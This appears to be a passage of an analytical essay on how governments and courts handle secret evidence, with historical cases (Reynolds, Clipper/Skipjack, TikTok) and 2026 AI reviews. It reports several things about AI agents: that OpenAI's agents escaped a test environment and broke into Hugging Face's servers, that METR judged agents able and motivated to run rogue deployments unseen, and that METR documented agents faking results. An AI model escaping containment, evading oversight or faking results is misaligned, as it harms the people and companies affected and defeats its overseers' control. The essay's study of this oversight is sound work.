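The suspicion has some basis. Protect Democracy's page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), points to the administration's earlier retaliation against Anthropic. Public criteria would not remove the suspicion entirely, because outsiders still could not see the scores. But they would let a rejected developer name any rule that officials had broken, and let Congress ask why officials had treated two similar companies differently.

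Secret criteria also make it harder to find gaps in the tests. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published detailed accounts about six weeks later. Protect Democracy argued that the people now working on this problem cannot know whether the government's review tests for it. The published accounts described an attack that was already over, so they do not show that officials could safely publish tests still in use, but officials could still say which kinds of failure they look for.

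### What the programme has done to releases

The government was influencing releases before it had a written framework. Its messages about trusted partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. According to 高, officials had to approve access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the arrangement a "soft compliance" system, since a company could hardly refuse once the White House decided that its model was a security risk. The export order had recently shown what might happen to a company that refused.

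Events since August are harder to establish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive". He did not say whether the review had delayed the model or changed its safeguards. The messages continue until 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners after the framework was finished. The index does not show how many models the 28 messages concerned, or whether officials objected to any of them.

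The public generally cannot tell whether a model passed testing or was never tested. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even disclose that a review took place. When a company releases a model without comment, officials may have examined it and been satisfied, or they may have had doubts but let the release proceed. The model may also have scored below the threshold, or the company may never have submitted it. For Astra, Altman's statement rules out only the possibility that the model was never submitted. Open-weight models are an exception, because the framework reportedly excludes them.

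In the models of disclosure described earlier, companies with good results announce them, and people draw conclusions about those that stay silent. That reasoning fails here because outsiders do not know whether a company is free to publish its result or what a good result would be. The government could solve part of the problem by listing each AI model it has reviewed, without the results, after the model goes on sale.

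A separate agreement may eventually give the public another source of information. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in early December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. They also promised to announce by then how they would introduce internal controls, and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The commitments Reuters lists do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

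## Secret evidence in court

A company that wants a court to lift a technology control has a harder task than Protect Democracy, which sued to obtain documents. The company must show that officials acted unlawfully, even though some of their reasons may be secret. Each side in an American lawsuit can normally see and answer the other's evidence. If officials tell a judge that disclosure would endanger national security, the judge must decide how much of that right the challenger should lose.

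### How judges deal with secrets

Suppose officials ban a company's software because a classified report describes it contacting a foreign server every night. The company's engineers might know that the server only delivers updates, but nobody has told them about the report. A judge has five main options.

| Option | Who sees the report | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the public record | Nobody relies on it | Answer everything that counts against it |
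| Read it as ex parte evidence, which only one side shows the judge | The judge | Guess what it contains |
| Admit a lawyer with a security clearance | The judge and the lawyer | Have the lawyer attack it, without discussing it with the engineers |
| Give the company an unclassified summary | The judge, while the company learns the gist | Answer the allegation, but not its source or details |
| Accept the state secrets privilege | Usually nobody | Continue without it, or lose the case if that is impossible |

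A judge who reads ex parte evidence may catch an obviously weak case, such as one that rests on a report about a different product. But she cannot know about the updates, and only the officials who imposed the ban will explain the evidence to her.

Two appeals courts have required officials to share more than they wanted to. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit ruled on the case of Al Haramain, an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen over suspected links to terrorism. The judges held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary of the secret evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read it. They still upheld the freeze because they thought neither step would have changed the outcome. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farms near a naval site. The court held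 that Ralls had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence.

Defendants in criminal cases have stronger protection. A 1980 law lets prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary only if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence, and a judge can dismiss a charge if prosecutors will not disclose enough for a fair trial. Officials who defend a technology control, by contrast, may be able to withhold the evidence and still keep the control in place.

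The state secrets privilege removes evidence from a case, so officials who invoke it cannot also use that evidence to prove that a control is necessary. The privilege helps them most when the challenger needs the secret evidence to make its case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies that had failed to deliver a stealth aircraft to the Navy argued that the government had withheld information they needed to build it. Testing that argument would have exposed stealth technology, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood when they went to court.

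### The accident report in United States v. Reynolds

The Supreme Court set out the modern state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence. When they asked for the accident report, the Air Force replied that releasing it would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment.

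The trial judge wanted to read the report privately. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment six to three, although none of the justices had read the report either. The majority held that a judge should accept the government's claim of privilege if the circumstances show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, and should not automatically insist on seeing the document. The government had offered to let the widows question the surviving crew. The widows later settled for $170,000.

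The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found it through the internet. The report described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own orders required to prevent such fires, but it did not describe how the secret equipment worked. The families asked the courts to reopen the case for fraud. An appeals court refused in 2005, because the Air Force's statement could also mean that it wanted to protect information about the B-29 itself, which was still in service at the time of the lawsuit.

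On that reading, the Air Force told the truth, but the need for secrecy was much weaker than the justices had assumed. A judge who had read the report could have asked why the widows should not see the pages about heat shields. The Air Force also had a financial reason to hide those pages, so a judge had good reason to read them. One case cannot show how often officials misuse the privilege, and people are more likely to hear about a declassified document if it embarrasses somebody. But a court that always defers without inspecting the evidence is as likely to confirm a false claim as a true one, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. The ruling in *Reynolds* therefore gave the public no further reason to believe that the report contained military secrets.

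### Three lawsuits over encryption

In the encryption cases of the 1990s, judges mostly had to decide whether the government needed to give detailed reasons. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the code of several encryption programs, but that he would need a licence to export a disk containing the same code. Karn pointed out that anyone abroad could type the code in from the book.

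A federal judge in Washington rejected Karn's case in 1996. Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items belonged on the munitions list, so Karn had to rely mainly on the Constitution. The judge assumed that the code was speech, but applied a fairly lenient test because officials were not restricting it for its message. He treated Karn's argument that the control was futile as a foreign policy dispute for the President and Congress to settle, and accepted the government's general explanation about lost intelligence. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in 1997, after responsibility for most encryption had moved to the Commerce Department.

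Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a mathematics student at Berkeley, had more success. He objected to needing the government's permission to publish his own work. In May 1999, two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a system in which officials must approve speech before it happens. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought granting it would be inconsistent with national security, they had no firm deadline, and no court could review a refusal. The judges objected to this unchecked discretion and did not decide whether Bernstein's program was dangerous. The court withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

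Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in his case that source code was protected speech. It accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but said the government must show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction would directly reduce them. The judges found the evidence inconclusive and returned the case to the lower court, partly because the export rules had just changed.

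Karn's judge assumed that code was speech and still deferred to the government, so that view alone did not lead judges to demand reasons. The Ninth Circuit required a fair procedure, and the Sixth Circuit required evidence. The government never had to produce that evidence in Junger's case because by then it had removed most of the restriction. None of the three cases tested whether the NSA was right about the intelligence it would lose.

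### Why courts seldom examine export orders

A company can usually challenge a federal agency's decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency must then give the court the record on which it acted, and the court can overturn the decision if it is arbitrary or lacks adequate support. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from this review.

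The exemption can decide a case. *Contrary to National Security*, an article on the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that need special licences, contrasts those organisations with the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. Xiaomi used the 1946 law to challenge the Defense Department's decision to link it to the Chinese military, and in 2021 a judge suspended that decision because the department's reasons were inadequate. Organisations on the Entity List cannot bring the same claim, but they can argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted beyond their legal powers (ultra vires).

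Changji Esquel, a textile company, tried the second argument after the Commerce Department accused it of using forced labour in Xinjiang and put it on the list. The company disputed the accusation and also argued that the 2018 act did not let the department list companies over human rights. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend the listing. The company had to show that the department had violated a clear and specific limit on its power, and an arguable mistake about the law was not enough.

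Under this test, officials may not need secret evidence in court, because the judge asks whether Congress gave them the power to act. They can win without proving that the danger was real. If a court had ruled on the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, it might have decided only whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Amazon's report would have had little bearing on that question. A free-speech claim could have forced the government to give reasons, as in Junger's case, but the challenger would first have had to persuade the court that the order restricted speech.

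An affected company can try to obtain the evidence under the Freedom of Information Act instead. In September 2023, lawyers for Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese chip maker, asked for the proposal that had led the Commerce Department to list the company in December 2022. WorldECR (2025) reports that in October 2025, almost three years after the listing, Judge John Bates found the department's reasons for withholding the records insufficient because it had merely recited that releasing classified information would cause damage. Even if a company obtains its file, the 2018 act still bars it from bringing an ordinary challenge to its listing.

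The limits on judicial review keep judges out of foreign policy and let officials act quickly. Moloney (2025) defends the department's expertise in finding foreign buyers who might misuse American technology, but criticises the listings for long delays and a lack of transparency. Donohue (2026) finds that courts have recently become less willing to defer on matters involving national security. That trend will help companies subject to export orders only if a court has the power to hear their arguments.

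### The supply-chain designation of Anthropic

In March 2026, during a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. When Anthropic challenged the designation, the Pentagon had to produce a record, and missing evidence helped decide the first ruling. Anthropic (2026) told an appeals court that one determination, dated 3 March, did not reach it until 19 March. By then it had already sued in California.

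The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the memo, the government warned that Anthropic could disable its model or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might contain backdoors. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the record to explain, even in general terms, how Anthropic could do this. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut this.

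At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That may be a sound reason to worry about hidden behaviour in every developer's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's were no riskier in this respect. The government's remaining claim was that officials could not trust the company, which rested largely on its public criticism of them. The official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic two days later about a new contract, saying the two sides were "very close". On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and that the designation was arbitrary.

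A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The law that Lin applied covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law behind the parallel designation covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product. The majority did not need evidence of backdoors or bad intentions, because Anthropic openly trains its models to refuse some tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision and having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. How much evidence the government needed therefore depended heavily on the risk each law covered.

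### TikTok v. Garland

The government had a much fuller public case against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would in effect ban the app in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok and several of its users argued that this violated their freedom of speech. The government filed classified evidence in response, and kept it from the challengers' lawyers as well as the public, according to Razdan, in *Will US law banning TikTok prevail on secret government evidence?*

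In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit let the government file secret material but decided the case on the public evidence alone, much of which appears in the opinion. The challengers had asked for a special master, an independent person who could recommend findings on disputed facts, but the court considered this unnecessary.

| Government's claim | Public evidence | TikTok's reply |
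|---|---|---|
| TikTok collects a great deal of personal data | TikTok's own privacy policy | The government had some details wrong, such as how precisely the app tracks location |
| China could obtain the data | Chinese laws on access to company data, and TikTok's statements that its American and global operations were closely integrated | It stored sensitive data in the United States and had offered further safeguards |
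| China wants such data | Officials' sworn statements about earlier thefts, including financial data on 147 million Americans | China had easier ways to get it |
| China could secretly change what Americans see | Officials' statements that ByteDance had censored content outside China at the government's demand | This was speculation |

The last claim was the weakest, because the government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated TikTok's content in the United States. The D.C. Circuit accepted the claim anyway, partly because TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction. A court can reasonably hold such silence against a company that knows the facts and is free to state them, as in the economists' models of disclosure. TikTok could be expected to answer only because the government had made the accusation in public.

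The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. It relied only on the danger to personal data, and noted that it had decided the case without reference to the classified evidence. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws that burden speech without targeting its message. The test requires a law to serve an important government aim without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. The government could rely on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and did not have to prove that China had already taken Americans' data from TikTok.

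The public record could support that inference because TikTok hardly disputed what data it collected or how somebody could misuse it. The company mainly argued that China was unlikely to demand the data. The justices gave substantial weight to Congress's prediction on that point, and could also see that officials had negotiated with the company for two years before rejecting its proposed safeguards. The test resembles the one in Junger's case, but the government could show far more evidence against TikTok because information about the company's data and ownership was public, whereas in Junger's case the NSA had sources and techniques to protect.

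Secret evidence may still have affected the result indirectly. Congress held classified briefings and hearings before it passed the law, and the courts deferred to Congress's judgement. If those briefings persuaded legislators, the judges gave weight to conclusions drawn from evidence that TikTok had no chance to answer. Some of the public evidence also consisted of officials' conclusions without the intelligence behind them. The free-speech group FIRE criticised the D.C. Circuit's decision for this reason, arguing that the First Amendment requires "a lot more than just the government's say-so".

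Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote separately, in part to welcome the Court's refusal to consider the classified material. He warned that "efforts to inject secret evidence into judicial proceedings present obvious constitutional concerns", and cited a 1959 decision that a person must usually have the chance to show that the government's evidence is untrue. He wrote that there might be a way to use classified evidence and still give the other side a similar chance, and suggested that Congress or the committee that drafts court rules consider it.

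The government won the case, but President Trump took office three days after the ruling and immediately ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the ban for 75 days. He later extended the delay.

### Special advocates in Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the person the court has excluded. Britain introduced them in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a man facing deportation as a security threat had no effective way to challenge the secret case against him. At first they worked mainly on deportation cases. The Justice and Security Act 2013 made them available in civil lawsuits generally. Canada adopted a similar system for immigration cases in 2008, a year after its Supreme Court struck down a procedure in which only the judge tested the secret evidence.

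A special advocate can challenge secret evidence in ways that a judge reading it alone cannot. She can cross-examine an intelligence officer, point out that two reports contradict each other, or argue that the government could safely disclose a page. She can also notice what officials chose to leave out. In *Reynolds*, a special advocate could have asked the Air Force which sentence of the accident report revealed a military secret.

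The main objection to using a special advocate is that she cannot freely take instructions from the excluded person after reading the secret evidence. In Britain she may talk to that person beforehand, but afterwards she needs the court's permission to discuss the case, and the government can object. The restriction guards against accidental disclosure, since even an innocent question can reveal what a secret report contains. It also prevents her from learning facts that only the excluded person knows. Most of Britain's special advocates opposed extending the system to ordinary civil cases and described such secret hearings as inherently unfair.

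Courts have reduced the problem by requiring the government to disclose more. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that the government must tell people under strict security restrictions enough about the allegations to let them give their special advocates effective instructions, even if the evidence itself stays secret. Canada's Supreme Court similarly held in 2014 that a person facing deportation on security grounds must receive enough information to answer the case. Canadian judges can also allow a special advocate to communicate with the person after the advocate has read the secret evidence. An older Canadian procedure went further and let cleared lawyers question the person after reading the evidence, as long as they did not reveal what they had read.

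These rules would be important in a dispute about technology, where the best answer to an allegation often comes from an engineer. In the earlier example, a special advocate might read that the software contacts a foreign server but not know that it is fetching updates. If the government had to disclose the allegation without the underlying evidence, the company could explain this to her, and she could check the explanation against the classified report.

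## Outside reviewers who see the secret evidence

A special advocate argues about secret evidence in a closed court, and the public learns only the result. A government or company can instead let outsiders examine the evidence and report a conclusion publicly. These cleared reviewers are not allowed to repeat what they saw, so readers have to judge the conclusion partly by the terms the reviewers worked under.

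Suppose an agency says that secret tests show an AI model could help people make nerve gas, and it invites three chemists to check. If the agency picks the chemists, it can leave out known critics. If it gives them only a summary, they can check whether the conclusion follows from the summary, but not whether the summary is accurate. If they have only two days, they can read the agency's analysis but not repeat the tests. Officials who clear the chemists' text might remove a dangerous recipe or an embarrassing criticism, and readers would not know which. If one chemist disagrees, the public will hear about it only if the terms of the review let her publish. As in the earlier worked example, the chemists' confirmation is also much weaker evidence if the agency chose what they saw.

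### Five experts and the Clipper cipher

When the White House proposed the Clipper chip in April 1993, it kept the chip's cipher, Skipjack, secret. NSA had designed Skipjack, and the public could not check whether it was strong or contained a trapdoor. President Clinton therefore directed that "respected experts from outside the government" see the details and publish their findings. NIST invited 11 experts, and six declined. Reviewers had to obtain security clearances and agree not to reveal how the cipher worked.

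The five who accepted described their work in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, July 1993). Some had ties to the government or the project. Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a national laboratory, and Stephen Kent already knew some of NSA's classified ciphers. David Maher of AT&T was working on a telephone device that would contain the chip and that the government had agreed to buy in significant quantity. These ties gave critics a reason for suspicion, but few people without any government connection could have compared Skipjack with the ciphers that protect military secrets.

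The panel met from 21 to 23 June at a defence research centre, where Skipjack's designer explained every feature and the head of NSA's evaluation team described its tests. The members then worked separately, met again for three days in July, and issued their report on 28 July. They acknowledged that an evaluation on NSA's scale would take many years of work, so they concentrated on reviewing how NSA had designed and tested the cipher. NSA told them that dozens of its staff had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year.

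The panel also ran tests of its own. Working at NSA, Dorothy Denning checked whether the encrypted text looked random and whether it showed any statistical connection to the key or the message. She used suggestions from Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, and NSA staff helped program and run the tests on an agency supercomputer. The panel also tried two keys that might have been weak, looked for a symmetry that halves the work of searching for a DES key, and studied whether differential cryptanalysis would work. These checks could have exposed a careless design but were less likely to expose a deliberate weakness, because a designer hiding one would make sure the output still looked random.

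Brickell and colleagues found no significant risk that anybody could break Skipjack by a shortcut. They also estimated how long it would resist someone who tried every key. A Skipjack key has 80 bits, 24 more than a DES key, so there are about 17 million times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, breaking Skipjack will cost as much after 24 halvings, or 36 years, as breaking DES did in 1993. The panel concluded that there was no significant risk from this kind of attack for 30 to 40 years.

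The panel also reported publicly that Skipjack would be just as strong if everybody knew how it worked, so the secrecy did not protect the people whose calls the chip would encrypt. It said the government kept the design secret because somebody who knew it could build a device that used the cipher but gave police no way in, and because foreign cryptographers could learn NSA's techniques from it.

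The government had not asked the panel whether the Clipper scheme was a good idea. NIST said in a letter that it had not set up the panel to give "advice or recommendations", according to *NIST Explains Clipper "Review"* (Sobel, 1993), a message from the campaign group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility that September. NIST may have chosen this wording for legal reasons, since a 1972 law requires most groups that advise federal agencies to hold open meetings.

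### The flaw outside the cipher

The panel heard a briefing on how police would access Clipper calls, but left its judgement of the whole system to a later report because some parts were still being designed. Matt Blaze found a flaw in the access system the following spring.

Each Clipper chip began a call by sending a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum, a short code that the receiving chip used to test whether the block was valid. Police who intercepted the block could use the serial number to get the chip's spare key from the government, then use the spare key to recover the key for the call. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted a block. But it had neither the sender's serial number nor its secret key, so it could check only the checksum.

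A 16-bit code has 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 will pass. A user could try random blocks on his own chip until it accepted one, then send that block in place of the real one. The other chip would accept it, and the two users could talk normally, protected by a strong cipher, while the block the police intercepted would contain no usable key.

Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that NSA invited him to its headquarters, let him take home an encryption card that used the same access system, and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. Most details of the access field were still classified, so he worked them out by changing single bits, reusing old blocks, and counting how many random blocks he had to try. He sent NSA a draft, and says that its staff took the result with good humour.

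Blaze, like Maher, worked for AT&T, and some of the company's executives could not understand why he would publish a flaw in a system it was selling. His managers at Bell Laboratories defended him. An employer with a stake in the result does not always silence a reviewer, but Blaze needed both NSA's permission and his managers' support to publish.

The government answered that the flaw did not matter much. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from June 1994, pointed out that callers' privacy was unaffected and that the search took 28 minutes by Blaze's own estimate, too long to set up a phone call. It also said that criminals could more easily use a different device. These were fair points, though the delay would matter less for stored files or email. NIST added that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the access feature.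 If so, officials had known of a weakness in the feature that was their main reason for proposing Clipper, and the panel's published report had not mentioned it.

Kehl and colleagues say the flaw Blaze found finally ended the scheme, but Blaze doubts that it could have succeeded even without the flaw. The government would have had to guard a growing store of everyone's keys, and Clipper needed special hardware when software was making encryption almost free. The panel had examined neither problem. In its favourable report, the panel said that Clipper would protect people's calls from eavesdroppers, but not whether the system would do what the government wanted it for.

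### Whether the panel's verdict held

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. The next day Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, published their first results after "several hours of analysis". Skipjack scrambles a message in 32 rounds, and they could break a version with 16 rounds faster than by trying every key. They soon found that removing three of the cipher's 320 simplest steps left a version that a personal computer could break in seconds. In their fuller paper, they concluded that Skipjack did not have a large margin of safety.

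They then came much closer to the full cipher with a new form of differential cryptanalysis, which relies on changes in the scrambled text that can never occur. If decrypting a pair of messages with a trial key would imply one of these changes, the key must be wrong, and the attacker eliminates keys until only the right one is left. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) reports an attack on 31 of the 32 rounds. It takes about a quarter as many steps as trying every key, but requires the encrypted versions of 17 billion messages chosen by the attacker and more than two million terabytes of memory. The attack does not extend directly to the full cipher.

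The panel's main finding therefore held up after the design was published. When NIST proposed to retire Skipjack, it still rated the cipher's strength at 80 bits, the full length of the key, which implies that NIST knew of no useful shortcut for breaking the cipher. Publication also supported the panel's claim that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping the design secret.

The panel looks overconfident in its forecast about trying every key. NIST proposed to stop using the cipher after 2010, 17 years into the 30 to 40 the panel had forecast, and NIST's *Block Cipher Techniques* lists its approval for encryption as withdrawn. Schneier (2016), in *New NIST Encryption Guidelines*, saw nothing sinister in this, since faster computers had made an 80-bit key too short. The panel had used DES as its benchmark because nobody had shown that they could break it, and EFF did so five years later.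 The panel's arithmetic may still prove right, but somebody who recorded an encrypted call in 1994 could keep it until computers were fast enough to try every key.

Readers of the 1993 report also could not learn how narrow the margin was, because the panel gave only a verdict. Public analysts later measured the margin and found that Skipjack was one round short of being open to an attack, though an impractical one. The panel could hardly have used a method that its inventors had not yet published, and five people with five weeks could not match years of work by anyone who was interested. Public analysts also corrected each other. A rival team had claimed attacks on versions with up to 28 rounds, and in 2001 another researcher found a mistake that invalidated several of them. If the Skipjack panel had made a similar mistake, only people with security clearances could have found it before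 1998.

### The National Research Council's cleared members

In November 1993, Congress asked for a broader, independent study covering all of encryption policy. The National Research Council formed a committee to carry it out, and the Defense and Commerce Departments, which both had interests in the outcome, paid for the work. The law directed NSA and other defence agencies to cooperate fully.

The committee was less vulnerable than the Skipjack panel to the complaint that the government had chosen sympathetic reviewers. It included Hellman, who had suggested tests to that panel, and Ann Caracristi, whom Reason describes as a former deputy director of NSA. Other members came from banking, computing, law and universities, and the council excluded anyone with a direct and substantial financial stake. The full committee met for 23 days and took evidence in public as well as in secret. Eighteen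 months after its first meeting, it finished a report of about 500 pages with no secret annex. Three of the 16 members did not have full clearance and had to rely on their colleagues about the classified material.

The members tried to ask the questions that suspicious outsiders would have asked. But when an agency did not mention something, they could not tell whether it did not exist or the agency was hiding it. The National Research Council gives two reasons to think the briefings were complete. Some members had long experience of classified work with the agencies and heard nothing that contradicted that experience. The agencies also had a strong motive to present their best case.

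The argument from motive is convincing only for evidence in favour of the controls. An agency that wanted to keep them would have gladly shown the committee a terrorist plot it had discovered because the plotters used weak encryption. It had no such motive to volunteer a study showing that its targets were already buying strong encryption elsewhere. The committee was therefore well placed to say that no secret fact settled the argument in the government's favour, but less able to say whether any undermined its case.

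The 13 cleared members said the debate could be conducted "on an unclassified basis", and they used briefings about the intelligence activities of particular countries to explain why. An official deciding how to treat one country needs to know whether it is friendly, but someone choosing a general policy needs to know only that some countries will always be friendly and others unfriendly. The committee also said it knew of no document, classified or public, that fully described the government's encryption policy, so officials were apparently not keeping a detailed plan secret.

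### Why the finding weakened the appeal to secrets

The National Research Council quotes a 1982 article in which Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, argued that officials could not publish their reasons for restricting information about cryptography, because the reasons were often more sensitive than the information. He wrote that public review of the secret evidence was "not feasible or workable", which would leave outsiders to decide whether to trust the government without seeing the evidence.

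The committee tested the familiar claim that anyone who knew the secrets would agree. Its cleared members had seen the evidence and still recommended relaxing the controls. Officials could reply that the members had given too little weight to intelligence and too much to trade, but anyone could join a dispute about how to weigh known interests. Officials could also claim to have new evidence, though they would have needed to explain why it changed the general policy when the earlier evidence had not.

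Campaigners used the finding at once, but simplified it. *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996), a bulletin from the Center for Democracy and Technology, summarised it as a finding that classified information "is not relevant to the policy debate". The committee had said that such information was often important to operational decisions. It cited press reports in 1986 that the United States had read Libyan messages about a bombing in West Berlin. Libya then changed its codes and bought better equipment from a Swiss company, so making that evidence public did real harm.

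The cleared members also accepted part of the government's case. The National Research Council committee found it unreasonable to remove all export controls in the short term, for reasons that security officials had explained. It recommended making products that used 56-bit DES easy to export if companies gave the government full technical details, and keeping some other controls to give the agencies time to adapt. Because the committee agreed with NSA on these points, its disagreement about secrecy is more believable.

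The distinction between policy and operations also limits what the finding implies for AI. People don't need secret evidence to debate whether the government should license powerful models. But in June 2026, officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used a particular jailbreak. Whether it had is an operational question, and the answer might properly come from an intelligence source. A cleared reviewer could have told the public whether the suspicion had a serious basis.

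The committee's chair believed that secrecy had harmed the government's cause. Dam (1996), in *Opening Statement*, told reporters that officials had treated much of the subject as "top secret" and that this had "led to considerable public distrust and resistance". This was the committee's judgement after many hearings, and he cited no measurement of public opinion. Closed briefings continued after the finding and could still be effective, since the House National Security Committee's vote of 45 to 1 came the following year.

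### The UK institute and METR

Unlike both of these groups, the British AI Security Institute tests the product itself, as it did with Mythos Preview. The British government funds it, so it does not need developers' fees, but it relies on developers to give it early access voluntarily. Another government can also block that access, as happened when the American export order cut the institute off from Anthropic's newest models. As with the American testing programme, the public cannot assume that a model the institute does not mention performed well.

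METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had a different kind of access for its May 2026 report on whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR (2026) says it also reviewed non-public evidence and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but had no editorial control.

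A company could therefore remove a fact but not rewrite a conclusion. If it removed the main fact behind a criticism, readers would see the criticism without its support and might give it little weight. Even so, METR published a conclusion that was unwelcome to all four companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents in use at AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run by themselves without people knowing.

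METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a narrower scope. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, report spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They examined what OpenAI's agents had done between 26 June and 13 July. They say they took no payment from OpenAI.

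The agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents had cooperated, but could not tell the public whether OpenAI had made another attack unlikely. Redwood Research said it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and was not confirming its claims. Readers could easily have assumed that it was, because the reports came out on the same day. Forlini (2026) covered them together in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and also discussed what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

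OpenAI could redact the investigators' text, so Wijk and colleagues stated at the top that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is easy to make and reveals no secrets, and readers can learn from it where a redaction might change their opinion. Cleared reviewers of government evidence could make the same kind of statement, and readers would have reason to ask why if it were missing.

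The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. An investigator who can only read the logs of an attack can describe what the agents did, but to find out why, she would want to run the same model again under slightly different conditions and see whether it still attacks.

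### Independence, scope and dissent

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could have more time than most earlier reviewers, and might notice evidence that nobody had thought to show them. The table compares the main reviews completed by then.

| Review | Reviewers | Subject | Limits on what they published |
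|---|---|---|---|
| Skipjack panel, 1993 | Five experts invited by NIST | Strength of one cipher | They could not reveal how the cipher worked |
| National Research Council, 1996 | 16 members chosen by the council, 13 fully cleared | Encryption policy as a whole | They could not reveal classified details |
| METR's risk report, May 2026 | METR's staff | Risks from agents inside four companies | Companies approved the use of non-public evidence, without editorial control |
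| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research | Agents' conduct during one incident | OpenAI could redact information, and the investigators noted important redactions |

Knowing who funded a reviewer isn't enough to judge its independence. The Defense Department helped pay for the National Research Council's 1996 study, but the study committee disagreed with the department's policy. METR and Redwood took no money from OpenAI, but they need its permission to do similar work again. An organisation that depends on repeated access has a reason to be tactful even if nobody threatens it, much like the encryption companies that criticised export licensing only in confidence. The National Research Council's committee had less reason to be tactful, because Congress had required the agencies to cooperate and the committee's work ended with its report.

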